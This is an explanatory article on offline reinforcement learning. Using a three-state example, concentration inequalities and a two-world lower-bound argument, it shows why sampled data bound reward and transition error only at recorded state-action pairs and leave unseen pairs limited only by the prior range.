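# Why an offline dataset cannot bound value error at states and actions it does not contain

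## What are value estimates, and what does an offline dataset contain?

Offline reinforcement learning estimates how good actions are from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. When the record contains an action many times in a given state, standard statistics bound the error in the estimated reward and in the estimated probabilities of what happens next. Any bound for an action that the record does not contain in that state must come from an added assumption, because the data do not limit the error there.

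Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses the rewards that follow actions to learn which actions to choose. Usually the program acts, observes the result and adjusts, but this is unacceptable in some fields. For example, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a partially trained program could not be allowed to treat patients. Hospitals do, however, have records of treatments chosen by physicians. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program learns only from such records.

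### Values and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and these further parts:

- a transition function P(s′|s,a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s,a), the average immediate payoff of taking a in s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

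"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s.

The value of an action, or Q-value, is the discounted sum of rewards that one can expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s with action a

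Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and E is the average over the randomness in the process and the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted by about 0.35. The discount also keeps the sum finite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) notes that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), because the most a policy can collect is 1 + γ + γ² + … . This interval is the prior range. It follows from reward limits known in advance and would be the same with no data.

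Summing rewards over an endless future is awkward, so most algorithms use a relation between the value of one pair of state and action and the values of the pairs that can follow it. This is the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′,a′) ], where s′ follows P(·|s,a) and a′ follows π(·|s′)

In words, a pair's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next pair. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, an algorithm replaces the average over the policy's next actions with the maximum over all available next actions. A Bellman backup sets a pair's value to the right-hand side of the equation. Levine and colleagues explain that if r and P are known exactly, repeating the backup at every pair makes any starting values converge to the true values. A learner has only estimates of r and P, or a sample of transitions in place of them, so it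 computes value estimates. The value error at a pair is the gap between its estimated and true values.

### An example with three states

A process with three states, A, B and Z, is small enough to work out by hand. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so all values lie between 0 and 10. State B offers a single action, "go", which pays 0 and leads to A. State A offers two. "Stay" pays 0.5 on average and leads back to A, while "leave" leads to Z, where the process then remains. The example leaves open what leaving pays and what Z pays at each later step. A learner receives 200 recorded transitions from this process:

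| State and action | Reward | Next state | Times in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, go | 0 | A | 100 |
| A, stay | 0.5 on average | A | 100 |
| A, leave | open | Z | 0 |
| Z, any action | open | Z | 0 |

The last two rows describe the process, and the learner has no access to them. Its data do not even show that leaving leads to Z.

Consider the policy that always stays, and write x for the value of staying at A. The Bellman equation gives x = 0.5 + 0.9x, so 0.1x = 0.5 and x = 0.5/0.1 = 5. Adding up the discounted rewards directly, 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 and so on, leads to the same total. From B the policy first collects 0 and then finds itself at A, so going is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. (These figures use the true average reward. The average of 100 samples will miss 0.5 by a little, and more samples shrink that error.)

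Neither calculation needed any information about leaving. But to decide whether staying is the best choice at A, we have to compare 5 with the value of leaving, and we know in advance only that this value lies between 0 and 10.

### Counts and data support

An offline dataset is a fixed collection of transitions, D = {(s, a, r, s′)}. Each transition records a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the recorded actions, and the learner may not know it. The target policy is the one whose value someone wants to estimate or improve.

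A pair's count, written |D(s,a)|, is the number of times it occurs in the data. The data support is the set of pairs with a count of at least one. In the example, these are (B, go) and (A, stay). An unseen pair has a count of zero.

The estimated reward of a pair is the average of its recorded rewards, and the estimated probability of a next state is the share of the pair's transitions that ended there. All 100 transitions from (B, go) ended in A, so the estimated probability of A is 1. The dataset contains no transitions from (A, leave), so both estimates are zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

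An algorithm still assigns a value to such a pair. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) derives that value in the simplest case, Q-learning, which applies the maximising form of the Bellman backup to one recorded transition at a time and keeps its values in a table. The paper proves that, on a fixed dataset, Q-learning converges to the best achievable values of a substitute MDP built from the counts. In this MDP, an unseen pair leads straight to an artificial end state and gives a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. With the same 200 transitions, Q-learning therefore values leaving A at 0 if the table starts with zeros and at 10 if it starts with tens.

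Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a table, so a neural network is used instead. The network outputs a value for every pair, including those not in the dataset. *For SALE* (2023), which studies how such networks represent states and actions, describes a network's output for a pair outside the dataset as "effectively a guess". These guesses also affect training, because the states in each update come from the data but the actions often come from the policy being trained, which may choose actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

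### Unseen actions and unseen states

The pair (A, leave) and the pairs at Z all have count zero, but the dataset contains state A 100 times and never contains state Z. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) uses a ratio that distinguishes these cases: the number of times an action appears at a state, divided by the number of times the state appears. The ratio is 0/100, or zero, for leaving at A, and 0/0, which is undefined, for any action at Z.

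At A, a cautious learner can restrict itself to actions with recorded outcomes, such as staying. It can't do this at Z, where the dataset records no actions, so it can only be cautious earlier, at the step that leads into Z.

*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an agent can reach an unrecorded state. The learned policy may take an unrecorded action that leads there, as leaving A does. The agent may start in a state outside the data, or a random transition may take it to a new state after a recorded action. The environment may also have changed since the data was recorded. Keeping to recorded actions therefore prevents only the first of these.

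How the data were collected also affects whether a state that occurs as an outcome has a recorded action. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), an introduction to the theory of the field, distinguishes datasets of independently sampled transitions from datasets collected by running a behaviour policy. In a continuous run, the state where one transition ends is the state where the next begins, so most states that occur as outcomes also have a recorded action. Independently sampled transitions are not linked in this way, so a state can occur many times as an outcome without any recorded action. The data in the example could come from 100 short runs that each start at B, go to A, stay once and stop.

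### Missed by chance, or never taken

A count of zero can arise because the behaviour policy never takes the action, or because it takes the action rarely and the sample happened to miss it. Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they compare treatments from patient records, and they have worked out the distinction with some care. Their term is positivity, the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, split it in two. In the notation of states and actions, deterministic positivity requires that the true probability of the action is above zero by some margin:

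π(a|s) ≥ ε > 0, where π is the behaviour policy

Stochastic positivity requires only that the action's share in the sample is above zero:

|D(s,a)| / |D(s)| > 0, where |D(s)| is the number of times the state occurs

If the first condition fails because the action is impossible, the second fails too. The second can also fail by chance even when the first holds.

Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a table of patients in which all 15 members of one group received the treatment. They describe two populations that could have produced the table. In one, members of that group can never go untreated. In the other, 1% of them go untreated, and the sample was "unlucky" to include none, although at that rate a sample of 15 contains no untreated patient about 86% of the time. The table is the same in both cases, so telling the populations apart requires background knowledge.

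The same arithmetic applies at A. If the behaviour policy leaves on 1% of its visits, independently each time, the probability of 100 visits without a departure is about 37%. If it leaves on 3%, the probability is about 5%. The 100 recorded stays are therefore decent evidence that the behaviour policy seldom leaves, but they give no evidence about the reward for leaving.

The difference between the two cases matters to anyone who can collect more data. At a leaving rate of 1%, another 10,000 visits to A would yield about 100 samples of leaving, while at a rate of zero they would yield none. Zivich and colleagues therefore treat the impossible action as a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the answer, and the missed action as a problem of estimation. They add that if even one variable is continuous, a larger sample does not fill every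 gap, because exact values hardly ever repeat. In robots and other systems with continuous measurements, almost any pair that a target policy picks is therefore unseen in the strict sense. A learner has to use data from nearby pairs, which requires an assumption about how similar nearby pairs are.

If the dataset is final, a pair missed by chance leaves the learner with the same gap as a pair the behaviour policy never takes. However, the literature's common label for such pairs, "out-of-distribution" (OOD), does not always mean a count of zero. Zhou and colleagues call an action OOD only if the behaviour policy does not choose it in that state, not if it is merely absent from the data. In their example, the behaviour policy mostly takes the top of three roads, occasionally the bottom one and never the middle one. A short record might lack both the bottom and middle roads, but only the middle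 one would be OOD in their sense. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts an action as supported only if the behaviour policy's probability of taking it exceeds a chosen threshold. If the behaviour policy chooses "leave" in state A 1% of the time and the threshold is 5%, then (A, leave) with a count of zero would be unseen, in distribution for Zhou and colleagues, and unsupported under the threshold.

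### Why an online learner can correct a wrong guess

Suppose the true value of leaving A is 2, but a learner initially estimates it at 8. Since 8 is more than 5, the learner prefers to leave. An online learner, which acts while it learns, then leaves and observes the rewards from leaving and from Z. Over repeated runs, its estimate falls towards 2, and once the estimate drops below 5, the learner goes back to staying. It loses some reward by leaving, but leaving also gives it the data to correct its estimate.

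An offline learner with the same guess arrives at the same preference, but it cannot test the guess by leaving A, and none of the 200 transitions shows what happens when it does. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the online process as a form of self-correction that the offline setting lacks, and Fujimoto and colleagues make the same point about errors of this kind in a fixed batch. The guess goes untested until someone uses the finished policy.

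An online learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can leave some errors uncorrected. If leaving were worth 8 and the learner's guess were 2, it would stay at A forever and never discover the error. Online algorithms therefore usually include some exploration, such as an occasional random action, and given enough runs they will try leaving. An offline learner cannot explore, because it learns only from data the behaviour policy has already collected.

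Online and offline learning are easy to confuse because many online algorithms also learn from stored data, some of it collected by much older versions of the policy. But online algorithms keep adding to that data as they act. Levine and colleagues note that one can make such an algorithm offline by storing all the data in advance and collecting no new transitions, though they warn that the result often does not work well.

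An offline learner could avoid unseen actions by copying the behaviour policy, but then it could not expect to outperform that policy. Levine and colleagues explain that a policy has to depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it, so the learner has to answer "what if" questions about courses of action that the data may not contain. They add that if the dataset has no transitions from the high-reward parts of the state space, the learner may be unable to discover them. They see no remedy and assume that the data cover the high-reward regions well enough. For the 200 transitions from A and B, that would mean assuming that the high rewards are not at Z.

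## How do samples bound the error in estimated rewards and transitions?

The 200 transitions from the three-state example include 100 samples of staying at A. A learner uses these samples to compute an average reward and an estimated distribution over next states, both of which will usually differ slightly from the true values. Two inequalities from probability theory bound these errors in terms of the number of samples.

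### The error in an average reward

Suppose staying at A gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average of 100 samples is exactly 0.5 only about 8% of the time. Averages such as 0.46 or 0.55 are common, and an average of 0.8 almost never happens. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds the probability of an error of a given size for bounded rewards with any distribution. Devroye (1991), in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, states it for independent random variables X₁ to Xₙ, where each Xᵢ lies between fixed limits aᵢ and bᵢ. The probability that their sum differs from its expected value by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ−aᵢ)²).

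If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every bᵢ−aᵢ equals 1 and the sum of squares is n. An error of ε in the average is an error of nε in the sum, so t = nε, and the inequality becomes

P( |r̂ − r| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where r̂ is the average recorded reward and r the true mean. To get an error bound, choose an acceptable failure probability δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

|r̂ − r| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ

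With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is √(ln(40)/200), or about 0.136. If the recorded rewards average 0.52, the interval for the true mean runs from about 0.38 to 0.66. The 95% confidence level means that if someone collected many such datasets, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true mean. Because n is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

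The bound widens in proportion to the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 50, it is 50 times as wide, or about 6.8. With no known limit on the rewards, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound, because a sample can easily miss rare, large rewards. For example, an action that gives a reward of a million once in 10,000 tries on average, and zero otherwise, has a mean reward of 100, but a sample of 100 tries would contain only zeros about 99% of the time.

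### The error in an estimated transition distribution

An estimated transition distribution has one error for each possible next state. The usual way to combine them is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences:

‖P̂ − P‖₁ = Σ |P̂(s′) − P(s′)|, summed over all states s′

If an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state Z with probability 0.1, but the estimate gives A probability 1, the L1 error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The largest possible L1 error is 2, which occurs when the two distributions share no states.

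Weissman and colleagues bounded this error in 2003. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates their result for n independent samples and S possible states:

P( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of states, which *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) calls Scheffé's identity. So if the L1 error is at least ε, the estimated probability of some set of states is too high by at least ε/2. For a set fixed in advance, the estimated probability is an average of zeros and ones, so the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which lacks the leading 2, limits the chance of such an error to exp(−2n(ε/2)²), or exp(−nε²/2). There are 2^S sets of states,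 but the empty set and the full set always have the right probability. Adding up the bounds for the other 2^S − 2 sets gives the inequality.

The example has three states and therefore six such sets: {A}, {B}, {Z}, {A,B}, {A,Z} and {B,Z}. Solving for ε as before gives

‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ √( 2 ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / n ), with probability at least 1 − δ

At δ = 0.05, ln(6/0.05) is about 4.79. With n = 100, the bound is √0.0957, or about 0.31. All 100 recorded stays led back to A, so an L1 error of at most 0.31 means the true probability of returning to A is at least about 0.845.

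That figure is cautious. Even if the true probability were 0.97, a run of 100 returns would have less than a 5% chance. The inequality is loose here because it must hold for every distribution over three states, including evenly spread ones, which are harder to estimate. *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) gives the original version, which is tighter for lopsided distributions. If every set of states had a true probability of at most 1% or at least 99%, and some set had exactly 1%, the bound at n = 100 would fall from 0.31 to about 0.20. But this version depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know.

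The bound also grows with the number of possible next states. With 1,000 of them, the same formula gives about 3.7 at n = 100, and it takes 349 samples to bring the bound below 2, the largest possible error. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, derive a tighter inequality for large numbers of outcomes, but more outcomes still require more samples. Berend and Kontorovich show that the average L1 error with k outcomes is at most √(k/n), which is about 0.32 for 1,000 outcomes and 10,000 samples. They also consider infinitely many outcomes, such as all the whole numbers. The error still shrinks to zero as samples accumulate, but it can shrink arbitrarily slowly, so no formula in n alone covers every distribution.

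### Independent samples and many pairs at once

Both inequalities require independent samples. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the data come from 100 separate runs with one stay in each, but it is less safe when early outcomes affect the number of samples. For example, if a hospital abandons any treatment after its first bad outcome, a treatment with a count of one has only a bad outcome on record, whatever its true success rate.

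The usual fix is to imagine that the outcomes of a state-action pair are listed in advance and that each visit uses the next entry. The first n entries are independent for any fixed n, so a bound that holds for every n at once also holds for whatever count appears in the data. Dividing δ among the possible counts gives such a bound. If the count could be anything from 1 to 100, the reward bound at n = 100 rises from 0.136 to about 0.20.

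A learner usually needs its bounds to hold for many state-action pairs at once, and a union bound can provide this. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* applies one across all time steps, states and actions. The bounds widen slowly as the number of pairs grows, because δ enters only through a logarithm. For a million pairs with 100 samples each, the reward bound would be about 0.30 for every pair simultaneously. The union bound can't make up for missing samples, because each pair's bound still depends on its own sample count.

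### What happens at small counts

The table gives both bounds for a single pair at δ = 0.05, with rewards between 0 and 1 and three states.

| Count n | Bound on reward error (largest possible: 1) | Bound on L1 error (largest possible: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 3.1 |
| 0 | none | none |

At n = 1, both bounds are true but useless because they exceed the largest possible error. The reward bound drops below its maximum error of 1 at the second sample (0.96), and the L1 bound drops below its maximum of 2 at the third (1.79).

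At n = 0 both estimates are undefined, so there is no error to bound. The formulas are undefined too, because both divide by n. If we put n = 0 into the original inequalities, the right-hand sides become 2 and 6, which are trivial bounds because every probability is at most 1.

### From two errors to the error in one backup

Offline reinforcement learning papers often compress the two inequalities into one assumption. A clear example is in Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces an algorithm, CQL, that trains deliberately low value estimates. Their Assumption D.1 is that, for every pair (s,a) in the dataset D, with probability at least 1 − δ,

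|r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)| ≤ C_r / √|D(s,a)|

‖P̂(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ C_T / √|D(s,a)|

The constants C_r and C_T depend on δ but not on the count n. For the three-state example, Hoeffding's inequality gives C_r ≈ 1.36 and the L1 inequality gives C_T ≈ 3.09. These values are the bounds at n = 1. Stating the result as an assumption allows for other cases, such as unbounded rewards that are very rarely far from their mean.

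The next step is to find how far these errors can move a Bellman backup. Take any current table of values Q, and write V(s′) for the average of Q(s′,a′) over the target policy's actions at s′. The exact backup is r + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′). The learner computes r̂ + γ Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) instead. Writing n for |D(s,a)| and subtracting one from the other gives

error = (r̂ − r) + γ Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) V(s′)

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

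|error| ≤ |r̂ − r| + γ |Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) V(s′)|

In the last sum, each difference in probability is multiplied by a value. Replacing every value by the largest one in size can only increase the total:

|error| ≤ |r̂ − r| + γ ‖P̂ − P‖₁ · max |V|

Kumar and colleagues assume that no reward exceeds R_max in size, so no true value exceeds R_max/(1−γ). They put 2R_max/(1−γ) in place of max |V|, without explaining the factor of 2. The larger figure does no harm, and it leaves room for value estimates up to twice the size of any true value. With Assumption D.1 for the other two terms, the result is

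|error| ≤ ( C_r + 2γ C_T R_max/(1−γ) ) / √|D(s,a)|

In the example, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, so values lie between 0 and 10. With 100 samples, the bound is (1.36 + 55.7)/10, or about 5.7. Without the factor of 2 it would be about 2.9, which is still large for that range. Each of the two inequalities can fail up to 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time. The reward term contributes only 0.14 to the bound. The transition term is much larger because a mistake about where an action leads can affect the estimates of all later rewards.

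Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler and tighter bound than the L1 bound, but only if V is fixed before the data arrive. Each recorded transition gives one number, its reward plus γV(s′), which lies between 0 and 10 if the value estimates do. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the average of 100 such numbers by 1.36. In practice, V comes from earlier backups on the same transitions, so the condition fails. The L1 bound still holds because it limits the error for every possible V at once, which also makes it looser.

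Kumar and colleagues also describe how a backup from few samples can be too high. If an action has several possible outcomes and the dataset contains only a good one, the backup gives that outcome probability 1. The bound allows for this, since the missing outcomes count towards the L1 error. It doesn't allow for errors already in Q, because both backups use the same Q. It covers the error that a single update adds, and these errors can accumulate over repeated updates.

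### The bound covers only pairs in the dataset

Assumption D.1 applies only to state-action pairs in the dataset, and so does everything derived from it. In the example, it covers (B, go) and (A, stay), but not leaving A or any action at Z. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same backup bound and states that it holds only for states and actions in the training data.

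The restriction is easy to miss because |D(s,a)| looks as if it could take any value, including zero. The count is also easy to confuse with |D|, the size of the whole dataset. Another 9,900 recorded stays would shrink the reward bound for staying to 0.014, but the count for leaving would still be zero. Kumar and colleagues substitute a very large finite number where the formula would divide by zero. To simplify their derivation, they also assume that every action occurs at least once at every recorded state. The 200 transitions don't meet this condition because they contain no departure from A.

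### Counts in continuous spaces

Exact values rarely repeat in continuous spaces, so nearly every recorded state-action pair has a count of 1, and every unrecorded pair has a count of 0. With a count of 1, the bounds exceed the largest possible error, and a count of 0 gives no bound, so a dataset with millions of transitions may give no useful count-based bound for any single pair.

McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* analyses the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next word drawn from a source will be missing from the sample. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of words that occur exactly once. Applied to state-action pairs, it is close to 1 when nearly all pairs in the dataset occur once, so even new data from the same behaviour policy would consist almost entirely of unseen pairs.

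More samples do not reduce the L1 error in estimated transitions if the next state follows a continuous distribution. The estimated distribution puts all its weight on recorded next states, which have probability zero under the true distribution, so the error is always 2, the maximum.

A continuous space can be divided into cells, with transitions counted by cell. Li and colleagues' proofs assume a table of states and actions, but they remark that most continuous spaces can be approximated this way, though the table may be large. Dividing each of eight measurements into ten intervals makes 100 million cells, so a million transitions would leave at least 99% of them empty. Dividing each measurement in half makes only 256 cells, with about 3,900 transitions in each on average, but then very different situations fall in the same cell.

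When we pool state-action pairs into a cell, Hoeffding's inequality still applies because it doesn't require the samples to have the same mean. But it bounds the error in our estimate of the average of the pairs' mean rewards. To bound the error for a single pair, we also need to know how much the mean reward can vary between pairs in the cell.

Suppose a state is a single number between 0 and 1, there is one action, and the mean reward changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance. With 10,000 samples spread evenly over equal cells, the error bound for a single state has a sampling part and a part for variation within the cell:

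| Cells | Samples per cell | Sampling part | Variation part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.1 | 0.143 |
| 30 | about 333 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.136 | 0.01 | 0.146 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.0001 | 1.36 |

The totals are useful only because of the assumed limit on how fast the reward changes, which the counts don't supply. Without that limit, the variation part could be as large as 1 in every row, because the reward might jump between two recorded states.

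### Where the count-based bound came from

Researchers developed these bounds for learners that can act. Kumar and colleagues credit the 1/√n form to earlier work on exploration. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees that hold with a chosen probability, credits Strehl, Li and Littman with the first systematic analyses of this kind for finite MDPs.

An exploring learner typically adds the error bound to its value estimate and picks the action with the highest total. Rarely tried actions have large bounds, so the learner tries them. As their counts rise, the bounds shrink, and the learner chooses the poor actions less often. An action with a count of zero has no estimate, so the learner may assign it the highest possible value, which would be 10 for leaving A. The learner then leaves A, and the count becomes 1.

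Offline methods often subtract the same bound instead of adding it, so that rarely recorded actions look worse. Kumar and colleagues point out that its accuracy then matters more. A bound that is too loose or badly calibrated can still produce useful exploration, but an offline learner can't collect data to make up for the bound's flaws.

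## Why is there no such bound for a pair that was never sampled?

No method can learn anything about leaving A from the 200 transitions. The count-based formulas fail because they divide by zero when the count is zero, but showing that every method fails requires a separate proof. The proof is short and uses two processes that would produce exactly the same data, although leaving A has a very different value in each.

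### Two worlds with the same data

The three-state example left open what leaving pays and what state Z pays. The "low world" and the "high world" fill these gaps differently and agree on everything else:

| State and action | Low world | High world | Times in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, go | pays 0, leads to A | the same | 100 |
| A, stay | pays 0.5 on average, leads to A | the same | 100 |
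| A, leave | pays 0, leads to Z | pays 1, leads to Z | 0 |
| Z, any action | pays 0, stays at Z | pays 1, stays at Z | 0 |

Leaving A is worth 0 in the low world and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in the high world, the two ends of the prior range.

Next we need the probability of the dataset in each world. Suppose, as before, that the data come from 100 short runs from B to A with one stay each, and that staying pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The steps at B are certain, so the probability of a particular run is

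Pr(run) = π(stay|A) × Pr(recorded reward | A, stay) × P(A | A, stay)

If the behaviour policy always stays, the probability of each run is 1 × ½ × 1, so any particular record of 100 runs has probability (½)^100. This is the same in both worlds because no factor in the product involves leaving or Z. If the behaviour policy stays only 99% of the time, each run's probability is multiplied by 0.99, again in both worlds.

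The same holds for any dataset. The dataset's probability is a product with one factor for each recorded choice, reward and next state. A pair that was never sampled contributes no reward or next state, so changing its reward or next-state distribution does not change the product.

This argument assumes that the behaviour policy is the same in both worlds. Treating an action's absence from the record as a sign that it is bad requires an assumption about what the people choosing the actions knew. Physicians who never give a certain treatment may know that it does harm, but the same record could come from physicians who had never heard of it.

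### Every estimate fails in one of the worlds

If the behaviour policy never leaves A, the data have the same distribution in both worlds. Any algorithm that uses the data to estimate the value of leaving A therefore returns an estimate q̂ with the same distribution in both. This holds even if the algorithm uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights of a neural network.

The error is |q̂ − 0| in the low world and |10 − q̂| in the high world. For any number q̂,

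|q̂| + |10 − q̂| ≥ 10

so at least one of the two errors is 5 or more. An estimate of 3 misses by 3 in the low world and by 7 in the high world.

The same reasoning limits the probability of success. Write p_low for the probability that the estimate misses by at least 5 in the low world, and p_high for the same probability in the high world. An estimate of 5 or more is such a miss in the low world, and an estimate of 5 or less is such a miss in the high world. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so

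p_low + p_high ≥ 1

At least one of the two probabilities is therefore 50% or more, so any error bound smaller than 5 for leaving fails at least half the time in one of the worlds. The error bound of 0.136 on the average reward for staying fails at most 5% of the time, whatever the true reward distribution between 0 and 1.

Reporting an interval instead of a single number doesn't help. At least 95% of the time, a 95% confidence interval must contain 0 in the low world and 10 in the high world. The interval has the same distribution in both worlds, so at least 90% of the time it must contain both numbers, and therefore the whole prior range.

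An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns 5 has an error of exactly 5 in both worlds, and at most 5 in any world where the value lies between 0 and 10. No algorithm that uses the data has a smaller worst-case error. An algorithm that returns 0 would be exactly right in the low world, but its user could not tell from the data that it was right.

### Half the prior range

The same argument gives the general result. If a pair was never sampled and prior knowledge allows its value to be anywhere from L to U, every estimate has a worst-case error of at least (U − L)/2. The midpoint of the range achieves this minimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum is 1/(2(1−γ)), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99.

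Statisticians call this kind of proof Le Cam's two-point argument, after Lucien Le Cam. In its general form, the two worlds may produce somewhat different data. Any rule that uses the data to decide between them has two error probabilities, one for each world, and these add up to at least

1 − (largest difference between the probabilities that the worlds give to any set of datasets)

If two worlds differ only at leaving and the behaviour policy never leaves, the largest difference is 0, so the errors add up to at least 1. If staying is a recorded pair and gives an average reward of 0.5 in one world and 0.6 in the other, the difference grows as the dataset records more stays, so the errors can shrink.

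How much partial knowledge of the process helps depends on what the learner knows in advance. Suppose a programmer wrote the reward function, so the learner knows every reward but not where leaving leads. The reward is 0 for leaving and 0 at every step in Z. Add another unrecorded state, Y, which gives a reward of 1 at every step and which the learner can never leave. The value of leaving is 0 if it leads to Z and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it leads to Y. The unavoidable error is still 4.5, half the difference between those values.

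Suppose instead that the learner is told that leaving leads straight back to A, so only the reward r is unknown. Leaving once and then staying is worth r + 0.9 × 5, which lies between 4.5 and 5.5, so the unavoidable error falls to 0.5. This improvement depends on knowing where leaving leads, which can't be learned from these data.

Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove a version for problems with a single decision and a single reward. The estimator knows both the target policy and the behaviour policy exactly, and must estimate the target policy's average reward from n independent draws. Average rewards lie between 0 and R_max. For any set B of actions, the worst-case mean squared error is at least

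¼ × max( R_max² π(B)² p_B , V₁/n )

Here π(B) is the probability that the target policy picks an action in B, and p_B is the probability that all n draws miss B. V₁ measures reward noise, with more weight on actions that the target policy takes often and the behaviour policy takes rarely. V₁/n is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and the other term is the error from actions missing from the data.

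The derivation of that other term again compares worlds that differ only at unseen actions. On datasets that miss B, the estimator's average output is the same whether the actions in B give a reward of 0 or R_max. The true values in these two worlds differ by R_max π(B), so in one of them the average output is wrong by at least half that difference. Squaring half the difference and multiplying by p_B gives the term.

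If the behaviour policy never takes an action, the probability p_B that the dataset lacks that action is 1 at every sample size. For a target policy that always takes the action, the root-mean-square error is at least R_max/2, or half the range. This lower bound is proportional to how often the target policy takes the action, so it is 0.15 R_max for a policy that takes it 30% of the time.

Offline data cannot distinguish two games that differ only in the payoffs of an action the data never include, whether the difference is large or small. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) gives an example with three players who each choose 0 or 1. In the recorded games, player 1 always chooses 0, while the others choose 1 with known probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. If player 1 switched to 1, the average payoff would be 0.50 in one candidate game and 0.55 in the other. Any rule for deciding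 which game produced the data chooses the second game with the same probability x under both. The rule is therefore wrong with probability x if the first game produced the data and 1 − x if the second did, so its worst-case error probability is at least ½, which is no better than flipping a coin. The gap of 0.05 would be easy to detect with enough recorded switches, but the data contain none.

### More samples of the recorded pairs change nothing

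The proof holds for a dataset of any size, because each added transition multiplies the dataset's probability by the same factor in both worlds. The table compares the 95% confidence error bound for the average reward of staying with the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve for the value of leaving.

| Recorded stays at A | Reward error bound for staying | Smallest worst-case error for leaving |
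|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 5 |

With unlimited samples of (A, stay), the learner would know the exact reward and transitions for that pair. These are the same in both worlds, so the learner still could not tell which world it was in.

Steier states a similar limit in terms of the concentrability coefficient, which is larger when the data cover the target policy's states less well. A learner needs more samples when the coefficient is larger. If the target policy reaches states that are missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite, and Steier writes that consistent policy improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

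A related result concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded behaviour. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs two MDPs that differ only in which of two actions is good at one state. It proves that one class of value-based algorithms cannot guarantee an error below 1/4, even with infinite offline data. This result is narrower than the two-world proof, which covers every algorithm.

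### How the claim appears in the literature

Li and colleagues write in *Dealing with the Unknown* that "it is impossible to bound the error outside the training dataset", because the dataset contains no rewards or transitions for pairs that were never sampled. The paper introduces PessORL, an algorithm that trains low values at unfamiliar states. Li and colleagues first derive a guarantee for every state by assuming that the learner knows the reward function and transitions exactly. When they allow for sampling error, they restrict the guarantee to pairs in the dataset.

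Li and colleagues repeat this sentence in their appendix, after Lemma A.1, their version of the backup bound, but they do not prove the impossibility. The two-world argument proves a slightly weaker claim, because a known limit on rewards, such as the R_max in their lemma, bounds the error everywhere. The data cannot improve on that bound at an unseen pair.

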